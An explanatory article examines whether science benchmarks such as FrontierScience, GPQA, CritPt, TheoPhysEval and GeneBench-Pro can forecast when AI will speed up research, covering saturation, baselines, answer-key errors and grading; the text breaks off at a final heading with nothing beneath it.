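# Science benchmarks as a way to forecast when AI will accelerate research

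## What research acceleration means and what a benchmark can measure

A science benchmark is a fixed set of scientific questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI systems. Some developers and forecasters now also want to use these tests to estimate how much AI can contribute to research and when it will make research go faster. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, presents several hundred expert-written problems in physics, chemistry and biology, and argues that unsaturated benchmarks "will be important to measure and forecast models' ability to accelerate scientific research".

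A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Wang and colleagues give the example of GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by PhD-level experts, on which OpenAI's models went from 39% to 92% in two years. MMLU, an older test of knowledge in 57 subjects, also became saturated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and its human authors checked, gives MMLU scores of about 43% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, followed by many models in the high 80s. It puts human experts at around 90%. Near the maximum, a much better model gains only a point or two, so forecasters can no longer use the trend in scores to predict progress.

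OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), the post that announced FrontierScience, makes the same claim but uses "more difficult" instead of the paper's "unsaturated". Difficulty alone is not enough, because a test on which every system scores near zero also gives a forecaster no trend. A useful benchmark needs scores that can still rise or fall measurably.

### Terms

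Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned saturation into a number. They take the five best models on a benchmark, with scores from s₁ down to s₅, and divide the gap between the top and the bottom of that group by the statistical error one would expect in the gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

S = exp(−R²)

Here m is the square root of the number of questions, chosen to keep very large tests from looking more precise than they are. S runs from 0 to 1, and 0.9 or more counts as very high saturation. Suppose a biochemistry laboratory writes 100 questions on protein purification. If the five best models score between 88% and 92%, S is about 0.91 and the test is of little use for ranking them. If they score between 30% and 60%, S is about 0.14 and the test is still useful for ranking them.

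Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks, more often in the older ones. Benchmarks put together by experts took longer to saturate. Keeping the questions private seemed to make little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure. One weakness of the index for forecasting is that it measures how closely models' scores cluster, regardless of how high they are. Five models tied at 25% would count as highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from true saturation. Changing the index's discount for test size also moved roughly four in five benchmarks to a different category, although the ranking from least to most saturated stayed much the same.

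A *human baseline* is the score that qualified people get on the same tasks under stated conditions. In the laboratory's case, ten biochemists might have three hours to answer the 100 questions without AI, and average 70%. Models can all beat that average and still differ widely in their scores, so passing the baseline does not saturate a test. FrontierScience has no human baseline. Wang and colleagues leave it to later work and note that, because the questions are so specialised, a fair baseline may require experts from each speciality.

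*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It happens if the laboratory posts its questions and answers online and a developer later trains a model on a copy of the page. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was given MMLU questions with one answer option removed and correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included the test. Wang and colleagues published 160 of their problems and held back the rest, so a much higher score on the public set would suggest contamination.

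*Uplift* is the measured difference in speed or success between people working with AI and people working without it. If a laboratory randomly gives 20 of its 40 trainees an AI assistant, and those 20 finish a cloning protocol a day sooner than the others, the uplift is one day. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, describes the usual design, in which one group has AI tools and the control group has only basic internet access. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the concept as not well defined, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting uses of the term. RAND researchers use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for help that AI might give to people with harmful aims,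 and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the improvement of one model over another. "Uplift" also suggests a gain, but a trial can find that AI slowed people down.

*Automation* is the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI research and divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation ranges from an AI system that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. Jedlička's survey *Quo Vadis?* (2026) draws similar distinctions across the sciences and includes "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system directs robots that handle the equipment. A chemistry group that lets such a system choose and run the night's reactions has automated part of its work, whether or not the group learns anything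 sooner.

*Research acceleration* is a rise in the rate at which a group or a field produces valid results. A laboratory has accelerated if it used to establish four reproducible enzyme mechanisms a year and now establishes six. Writing up the same four in half the time would not count, because the number of results per year stays the same.

### From a score to faster science

Predicting research acceleration from a benchmark score requires a series of inferences. A high score shows that a system succeeds on the test tasks, which suggests that it would succeed on comparable tasks in real research. That success may make researchers more productive, more productive researchers may produce more valid results, and more valid results may speed up a field. Any of these inferences can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

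A score shows success on the test tasks only if the answer key is right, the questions are new to the model, and the grading rewards correct work. Grading is easy when the answer is a number. In the open-ended part of FrontierScience, another AI model marks each answer against a ten-point list, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result then depends on how well that model marks. Chan and colleagues point out that scores also vary with the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and budget, so figures from two evaluators may not be comparable.

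A benchmark can predict performance on real research only if its tasks resemble that research. Research evaluators call this construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability in question rather than a narrow substitute that is easy to mark. Our biochemistry laboratory can write a question about why a purification failed, but it is much harder to test whether a system would have noticed the failure or known that the protein was no longer worth pursuing. Wang and colleagues say that their problems come with a constrained statement, use only text, and leave out laboratory work and most of the process of proposing new ideas. Chan and colleagues make a similar criticism of benchmarks for AI research, which mostly cover software engineering and omit the ambiguous goals, long projects and messy feedback of real research. They conclude that rising scores can show that automation is getting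 closer without showing how far off it is, which limits their use for forecasting when it will arrive.

A system that can do real tasks raises a researcher's productivity only if it saves more time than the researcher spends instructing it and checking its work, and only if those tasks previously took up much of the day. Most benchmarks don't measure this because they test AI working alone. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to compare how people and AI perform separately and together on the same tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists problems with such trials: control groups that secretly use AI, developers who update a model partway through, and short, artificial tasks that don't much resemble a real job. It advises readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one model, one task and one group of people.

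More productive researchers produce more valid results only if no other stage of the work holds them back. If a cell-biology experiment takes ten weeks, nine of which the cells spend growing, an AI system that halves the remaining week of human work shortens the cycle to nine and a half weeks. The laboratory then completes about 5% more experiments a year, unless it also has the incubators to run more of them side by side. Growth time is the bottleneck, the stage that limits the overall pace however fast the others become. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own researchers use AI agents, OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take a growing share of their effort, and names computing power as a further limit. It also says that overall progress will probably lag behind its figures on code and experiments. The extra results must also be valid, because ten new findings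 may do a laboratory more harm than good if eight of them are wrong.

A field speeds up when other groups can check, use and build on the new results. Measuring the speedup also requires knowing how fast the field was moving before. For AI research, one rough measure is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, which Chan and colleagues propose tracking. An equivalent for cell biology is hard to name. Sarma and colleagues add a caution that applies well beyond AI: faster inputs to research do not guarantee faster outputs, because a field may need more and more automation just to keep up its present pace.

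A low score on a question-and-answer test is also poor evidence that AI is not accelerating research somewhere. A general-purpose chatbot might do badly on every science benchmark while a specialised system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, transforms the work of a whole discipline.

### What counts as the threshold

People who say AI will "accelerate research" have at least four different thresholds in mind, but forecasts often give a date as if there were only one.

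The lowest level concerns which research tasks AI can do. OpenAI's first goal was an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take an experienced scientist several days. OpenAI says that it has reached this goal by its own measurements, though people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its next goal, with a target date of March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Both definitions describe what a system can do but not how much it would speed up research.

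Another possible threshold for acceleration is a specified percentage gain in researchers' productivity, such as 25% more output per hour, which is equivalent to doing the same work in four-fifths of the time. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which work it covers. If coding takes up a third of a researcher's week, a 25% gain in coding productivity frees about 7% of the week. A survey about coding speed could therefore produce a very different percentage from one about completed research, even in the same laboratory.

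A sustained doubling of the pace of progress is a much stronger condition, because a whole field or company must make two years of progress, at the old rate, every year. The definition also needs a minimum duration for "sustained". Under a loose reading, one good year after a breakthrough would qualify, and a large purchase of computers might too, even without any help from AI.

The most demanding threshold is six years of progress in two. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, developed a definition with the Forecasting Research Institute for a pilot survey. It is based on effective compute, the computing power used to train AI models, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms. Progress meets the threshold if effective compute grows by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it did over an earlier six years. Because growth compounds, this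 is a steeper condition than "three times as fast" may suggest. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g⁶ in six years, and matching that in two years requires a factor of g³ each year. If g were 10, an invented figure, doubling the pace would mean 100-fold growth a year and tripling it would mean 1,000-fold growth.

Sarma and colleagues suggest a different kind of marker, the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. A laboratory could reach that point years before its output doubles, because the tasks that aren't automated could still limit its speed, and its output might never double. The few-day task and the doubled pace could also arrive years apart, so a forecaster who says 2026 and one who says 2035 may disagree only about the definition.

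Even a careful definition leaves some confusion. METR reports signs that some participants in its survey read the question about compressed progress in different ways, despite the effort put into its wording. Companies also revise the documents that set their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2, and by July 8 the company was using *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anyone who claims that a system has crossed a company's threshold should say which version they mean.

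## Expert-written science questions

Before FrontierScience, the standard science test for frontier models was GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions and tried to make them hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA in its experiments, reports that skilled people from other fields scored only 34%, nine points above guessing, even though they spent more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in November 2023, and its GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

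It is less clear which human score to compare these figures with, because published expert baselines range from 65% to 81.2%. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65% on the full set, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. Wang and colleagues give 70%. The 81.2% figure is for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that is now the usual version for testing frontier models. Diamond favours questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection raises the expert score, so someone with the relevant PhD who saw the questions for the first time would probably score lower. GPT-5.2 beats all of these baselines, but the date when models overtook experts depends on which baseline a forecaster uses.

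### How FrontierScience works

A model can get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the other options, so its score doesn't show how it reasoned. FrontierScience has two sets of questions without answer options. For the Olympiad set, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 former medalists and national coaches from international science olympiads to write short problems with a single checkable answer, such as a number, a formula or, in biology, a phrase. For the Research set, 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote open-ended problems like those that come up as one part of a research project.

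Wang and colleagues estimate that each Research problem takes at least three to five hours to solve, but they report no timings of scientists solving them. Their guidelines for problem writers give the same range as the time "to draft", so it is somewhat unclear what the figure measures.

Writers tested their drafts on OpenAI's internal models. If a model answered an Olympiad question correctly, the writer had to change it, and if a model scored highly on a Research question, the writer dropped or heavily reworked it. Benchmark designers call this adversarial filtering. At least one other specialist then checked each Olympiad question, and at least two checked each Research question. The team discarded any question that the writer and reviewer could not agree on. Experts narrowed more than 500 Olympiad and 200 Research questions down to the 100 and 60 that OpenAI published.

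Filtering out questions that models can already answer keeps a test hard, but the scores then understate how well models handle ordinary questions in the field. If a biochemistry laboratory drafts 100 questions and discards the 60 that a model answers correctly, that model will score close to zero on the remaining 40, even though it could answer most of the original set. Filtering also distorts the trend line that a forecaster would extrapolate, and it can distort comparisons between developers. Wang and colleagues expect FrontierScience to be biased against OpenAI's models because they used those models to filter the questions.

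The Research set takes more work to mark than the Olympiad set. The writer of each problem supplies a rubric, which lists separately scored items worth ten points in total. An answer counts as a success if it earns at least seven points. One published chemistry problem is about a plastic designed to conduct electricity. Chemists first make a soluble precursor chain, then oxidise it into the conducting form. The task is to explain why they take this route and use a particular catalyst, how the oxidation can work under mild conditions, how the plastic's structure determines its electronic properties, and why the method matters.

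The rubric has ten items worth one point each. Four cover structure and electronic properties. One of these requires an answer to explain that a flat molecular backbone helps charge move both along a chain and between neighbouring chains. Another gives half a point for explaining why the plastic takes up extra electrons easily and half for explaining why it stays stable afterwards. Three items cover the reaction mechanism, including a specific proposal that the weak base and the oxidant first form a complex. The remaining three cover the catalyst, the advantages of the precursor and the wider significance of the method.

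An answer could therefore get the whole reaction mechanism wrong and still pass with exactly seven points if it earned every other point, while one that explained the mechanism perfectly but earned only half of the other points would fail with 6.5.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, marks the answers. Wang and colleagues instruct it to follow the rubric even where it looks wrong, so mistakes in the rubric carry over into the scores. They report that its marks did not differ meaningfully from human marks, but their guidelines allow a gap of up to half a point, which is enough to turn a 6.5 into a pass.

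### What the FrontierScience scores show

Wang and colleagues tested nine models. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the Olympiad set with 77%, one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. On the Research set, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for the top score of 25%, and GPT-5 scored higher than its successor, GPT-5.1.

The settings may explain part of GPT-5.2's lead. It ran at a higher reasoning effort than the other models, so it could generate more text while working through a problem. Raising the effort increased its score from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad set and from 18% to 25% on the Research set. But OpenAI's older o3 did slightly worse on the Research set at high effort than at medium.

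A score of 25% on 60 questions is also imprecise. If the 60 questions are a random sample of the research problems one cares about, the standard error of the score can be as large as

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. The model's success rate on the whole pool of such problems could plausibly lie anywhere between 14% and 36%. Wang and colleagues ran each model 30 times and averaged the results. That cuts the random variation between runs to about a point, but it does nothing about the small number of questions. GPT-5.2's seven-point gain from extra effort is therefore probably real for these 60 problems, while a gap of a few points between two models shows little about which would do better on other research problems.

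The pass mark of seven can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. A model whose marks follow a bell curve around six points, with a standard deviation of one point, would collect 60% of all the points but pass only about 16% of the problems. If a later version averaged seven points, its success rate would rise to 50%, and at an average of eight points it would reach 84%. Wang and colleagues mention average rubric points as an alternative score, which would give forecasters a smoother series.

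The 25% is especially hard to interpret because there is no human baseline, which Wang and colleagues list as one of four limitations. The designers chose seven points as the threshold for a successful solution, and a competent scientist from a neighbouring speciality might also fall short of it.

All of these scores come from OpenAI, which also commissioned the questions, filtered them and supplied the judge. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), a comparison of 34 models, notes that most benchmark scores for frontier models come from their developers and that independent checks follow weeks to months later.

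### Errors in the answer keys

A model can also score badly because the test is faulty. More than 50 physicists built the CritPt benchmark from unpublished research problems, at the level of a graduate student starting an independent project. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still fail at complex physics tasks* reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models independently, measured 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.9% for GPT-5.1. The firm later measured 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores make CritPt look ideal for forecasting, because they started low, have clearly risen and still have plenty of room to rise.

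Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, argue that most of that room for improvement did not exist. They asked physicists to check six physics benchmarks, including CritPt and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-level academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. For each apparent failure, a specialist decided whether the model was wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its answer key was defective. Of 308 apparent failures, the specialists attributed 194 to defective questions or keys, 95 to graders and 19 to the models.

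Some of the faults are simple. One problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key gave √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader awarded zero. A CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two conventions to use, and the energies under the two conventions differ by a factor of four.

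The physicists removed defective questions or, in CritPt and in CMT-Benchmark (a test on the theory of condensed matter), repaired them where they could. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose on all three of the benchmarks that experts had written from scratch:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
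| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The increase on Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence than it looks. The physicists checked only the 98 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong in a separate run, and they removed the 86 that they found defective. Removing such questions raises the score even if no additional answers are marked correct. The original 47.3% is about 95 correct answers, and 95 out of the remaining 116 questions would be about 82%, slightly more than the score Ansari and colleagues measured. Defective questions also stayed in if the model's answer happened to match a wrong key. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved the removed problems correctly, so they were not simply the ones it found hard.

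CMT-Benchmark gives cleaner evidence because the physicists checked every question, whether or not the model had passed it. They repaired 29 questions, dropped one, and used the same grader before and after these changes. The score still rose by 26 points.

Ansari and colleagues did not have CritPt's official answers, so they derived their own for the 56 challenges their experts could cover. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before anyone repaired a question. The team concludes that most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation. Those differences may include more than wrong marks, because the team ran the model inside a coding harness with tools, and Artificial Analysis may have used a different set-up. The team also notes that Anthropic has independently reported corrections to CritPt.

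If Ansari and colleagues are right, GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 85% on CritPt, a score that a forecaster extrapolating from the published results would have expected only at some point in the future.

### Unpublished physics problems

A newer physics test had the same trouble with human answers and was already too easy for the best model by the time the test was released. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes how the test began. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a frontier model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected. He and a colleague then asked other physicists for their own unpublished problems.

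*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains the resulting 50 problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less without AI. The preprint appeared on 9 October 2026 and a revised version on 12 November, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). Some problems came from physicists' private notes. More often, the contributor changed the conditions of a calculation from a recent paper so that the old answer no longer applied. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for the hardest problems they could devise, but did not filter out problems that AI could already solve, because they wanted a fair sample of the calculations that physicists meet in research.

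One problem asks for the Page time of a theoretical black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come back out of it. An earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking special care at points where the equations break down. Raju, a co-author of the earlier paper, needed about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 failed because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

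To avoid relying on an AI judge, Chandra and colleagues turned most formulas into numbers by fixing the values of the variables. They then ran five agents on the problems, once with web search and once without. All the agents could write and run code. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 50.

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
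| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, each from a single prompt, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem. No agent solved the remaining problem, which requires reconstructing an equation from a plotted curve and whose solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

Most agents did almost as well without web search, although many of the problems rely on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This isn't contamination in the strict sense, because to their knowledge none of the answers was public when the models were tested. But they can't rule out leaks, since some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

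According to Understanding AI, leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results that Raju presented in September, and GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90% once the set was complete. The team then gave Astra the human solutions and asked it to explain where it had gone wrong. Its replies identified subtle errors in those solutions. The experts confirmed and corrected the errors, which brought Astra's score to 49.

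This kind of review can only raise a score. Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking the problems that Astra appeared to have failed. If Astra and the contributing physicist had made the same mistake on another problem, the recheck would have missed it. A shared mistake is unlikely when the physicist worked alone, because the answers are numbers that are hard to match by chance, but it is slightly more likely when the physicist had help from an AI model.

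The gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with web search is also weak evidence about which is better. Chandra and colleagues ran the full test only once per agent, and the two differed on three problems, all in Astra's favour. If the agents were equally good, all three differences would favour the same agent one time in four.

The 50 problems still separate the weaker agents well. The five agents' scores with web search range from 42% to 98%, so the test is far from saturated by the index that Akhtar and colleagues proposed. But a forecaster who tracks the best available system has almost nothing left to measure. Raju told Understanding AI that there would be no second version, because contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he said. He thinks people can still give models open research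 questions, but that doing so would no longer be an evaluation.

One alternative is to keep replacing the problems. *PHYRD* (2026) describes a "living" benchmark for theoretical physics that gets new problems as research progresses. In one part, models derive published results, and in the other, they work out what happens under changed conditions. New problems reduce contamination, but they don't solve Raju's difficulty if people can no longer write well-defined calculations that the best models fail.

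### Whether the skill carries over to research

High scores on expert-written questions help forecast research acceleration only if the skill carries over to other scientific work. Scores on quite different tests do tend to rise together. Among the 34 models in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, scores on GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.72 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs. But a model's SWE-bench Verified score predicted its GPQA Diamond score only to within about 16 points either way.

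Progress is also uneven across the sciences. GPT-6 Astra scored only 53.7% on *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of problems from materials research and development. Specialised training could raise scores faster than the general trend suggests. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much weaker general model, went from 36.7% to 55.4% after further training in materials research, about level with Astra. A forecast based only on general-purpose models would have missed that gain.

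Models do worse still when they have to weigh a body of evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares agents' conclusions with those of published systematic reviews, in which medical researchers collect and assess all the studies on a question. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine how much of an agent's answer is factually correct with how much of the review's conclusion it covers. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on 185 reviews, the best of seven recent models. The best score when the benchmark first came out was 0.337, so models have improved, but much less than on the physics tests.

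*PHYRD* points out that even within physics, a correct numerical answer does not by itself show that the derivation is valid. It reports that the models' remaining failures include missing arguments and mistakes about theoretical structure as well as slips in algebra. The errors that remained after Ansari and colleagues' corrections were often of this kind too. In one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In others, it used a published result outside the conditions where that result holds, or overlooked a special case that the question allowed. A grader with an answer key catches such errors immediately, but in research someone has to notice them without a key.

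Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using set-ups like those that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents could not fully solve any of them, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 85% on five of the group's six corrected benchmarks.

According to Chandra and colleagues, physicists first build a theory, then decide which questions to ask of it, and then turn those questions into calculations. The team's 50 problems begin only after those three steps. In their experience, current agents are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier but still interesting one. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that physicists find dull. The team stresses that they could not quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

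Automating calculations would save some physicists more time than others. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that most of the work in his area is figuring out what to do, and that he is about 95% done by the time he has a calculation to perform. An agent that did his calculations instantly and without error would therefore shorten a project by about 5%. Physicists who spend most of a project on long calculations could gain far more.

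## Tests in which AI agents carry out research tasks

FrontierScience and TheoPhysEval give a model a fully specified question. Research often starts instead with files of measurements, some of them wrong, and no instructions about the method. To test how AI systems handle this, developers run them as agents, which act over many steps with tools such as code, files and sometimes web search.

Suppose our biochemistry laboratory gives an agent 500 readings of enzyme activity from two instruments and asks how much a mutation slows the enzyme. The agent has to open the files, notice that one instrument reads 20% too high, correct or drop its readings, choose a statistical model, write the code and check that the result makes sense. If the agent misses the faulty instrument, its answer can be wrong even if it does every later step correctly.

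Small error rates compound over a task. If a task requires n correct decisions, and an agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. With six decisions, an agent that is right 80% of the time at each step finishes 26% of tasks. At 90% it finishes 53%, and at 95% it finishes 74%. When a benchmark score doubles, the agent may have improved only modestly at each decision.

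The score also depends heavily on the harness, because evaluators give agents different tools, memory and budgets. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) runs models in several harnesses on common analyses of genetic data, and deliberately disturbs the tasks to test whether the agents cope. Limits on effort can matter as much as the software. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.5% on a cybersecurity test because of a 300-turn limit, but 11.5% with similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

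### How GeneBench-Pro works

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes 129 problems from OpenAI in genomics and related fields, including drug response, cancer and protein measurement. Each problem gives an agent data files, a short account of the experiment and a quantity to estimate, but no method. The agent works in a sealed computing environment with standard scientific software and no internet access. Each problem has between 3 and 13 decisions (median 6) where a plausible but wrong choice changes the answer.

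One problem concerns screening for a recessive genetic condition, which a child can have only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene. The agent has to estimate how likely a person in one ancestry group is to be a carrier despite a negative test, and then the risk that this person and a randomly chosen partner will conceive an affected child:

risk = (chance the tested person is a carrier) × (chance the partner is a carrier) × 1/4

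The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to work out. Some test signals look like a harmful deletion without being one. Two markers may belong to a single inherited variant, which the agent must count only once. The test misses more deletions in one ancestry group than in the other, which an average over both groups would hide. Only some potential partners have test results, but the question covers all of them. The correct answers are 0.0396 for the remaining chance of being a carrier and 0.00277 for the couple's risk, which implies that about 28% of potential partners are carriers.

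Li and Ho simulated all the data, including the patients in this problem, because real data often support several reasonable analyses. Suppose an analysis has three stages, and at each stage a competent scientist has an 80% chance of making the same choice as the person who wrote the answer key. About half of all competent analyses would then fail. Such a benchmark would look hard even if the agents made no mistakes, and adding stages would make it look harder.

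Li and Ho use simulated data, so they know exactly what caused each pattern and can adjust the data until only one answer is defensible. They can then run plausible wrong analyses to confirm that the results clearly differ from the right answer. They also check that small differences in judgement, such as a slightly stricter cutoff for bad readings, don't change the result. The answer key contains the value that a correct analysis would recover from the files, which may differ from the value used to generate them. If the simulation gives each of 1,000 people a 10% chance of being a carrier and 93 turn out to be carriers, the right answer is 9.3%.

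A script compares the agent's numbers with the answer key, and the agent passes only if every graded number is close enough. Grading therefore doesn't require an AI judge, as it does in FrontierScience. There is no partial credit, so an agent that goes wrong only at the last decision scores the same as one that fails at the first. Li and Ho defend this by arguing that an agent has not automated an analysis if its final answer is wrong, but they may add scores for separate stages later.

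Exact grading is still reliable only if the answer key is correct. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, and Li and Ho withdrew two of these because of fatal flaws. In one of the others, the key's stated method was a standard one for estimating genetic correlation, but its answer came from a different calculation. In another, a faulty formula made the simulated children resemble their parents too little. Li and Ho corrected both errors, but 47 of the final 129 problems had no outside review.

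Those 47 unreviewed problems may have wrong answer keys, like the ones Ansari and colleagues found in physics. The scores are somewhat reassuring, because wrong keys should lower the pass rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.1% of attempts on the unreviewed problems compared with 25.7% on the reviewed ones. But reviewers also suggested ways to make problems harder, which could explain the gap even if some of the unreviewed keys are wrong.

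Li and Ho acknowledge that their simulations don't reproduce the missing documentation, size and peculiarities of real studies. The agent also never has to decide which quantity is worth estimating or go back to the laboratory for more data.

The problems are long by the standards of AI tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) cites a survey in which reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. The paper gives a wider range of 10 to 40 hours. OpenAI reports no human scores or recorded times to compare with these estimates.

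### Scores on GeneBench-Pro

Li and Ho ran most models ten times on each problem, and ran the Pro versions and Claude Opus 4.8 five times. The table shows selected results at each model's best setting. The middle column covers 50 relatively difficult problems that OpenAI gave to Artificial Analysis for independent testing, but the scores in it are OpenAI's own.

| Model | All 129 problems | The 50 problems for Artificial Analysis | Share of problems never solved |
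|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 4.7% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 4.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 16.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 18.0% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 6.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 77.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, scored highest among models not made by OpenAI. An independent score of about 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 50 problems would be consistent with OpenAI's 28.7%, because those 50 problems are harder. A forecaster who put both figures on one trend line would wrongly conclude that performance had declined.

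The last column shows that failures are concentrated on particular problems. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 28.7% chance of solving every problem, it would fail all ten attempts on about four of the 129. It failed all ten on 59. Running the same model again on these problems would probably produce another wrong answer. The formula pⁿ therefore describes the average better than it describes any particular problem, since the model gets some decisions wrong almost every time.

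Compute makes a large difference. With no extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 3.7% of attempts and generated about 1,400 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of one). It passed 14.4% at the low reasoning setting, 22.5% at medium, and 28.7% at the highest, where it used about 33,200 tokens. Even at the low setting, it slightly outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, with a fifth of the tokens.

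"Best setting" can also mean different things for different models. The highest setting tested for GPT-5.5 was "xhigh", while GPT-5.6 Sol also had a higher one, "max". With both models at "xhigh", the score still rises from 12.0% to 26.8%, which is nearly all of the improvement. The choice of setting would matter more for GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model in the same family. It scored 10.8% at "xhigh" and 16.5% at "max", where it used more than twice as many tokens.

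In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1% on GeneBench-Pro. It also reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 28.7% in June. Sol is supposed to be the same model, but OpenAI calls the September edition of the benchmark "v13", so changes to the problems may explain the difference. Astra's gain over Sol is 4.8 points on the September edition, but subtracting Sol's June score would give 8.4. Results from the original benchmark are even harder to compare with these. Li and Ho (2026) introduced *GeneBench* in April with 103 problems, then dropped three, substantially redesigned 54 and added 29 for GeneBench-Pro. In June, OpenAI suggested that models might saturate GeneBench-Pro by the end of the year.

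### Noticing a problem without acting on it

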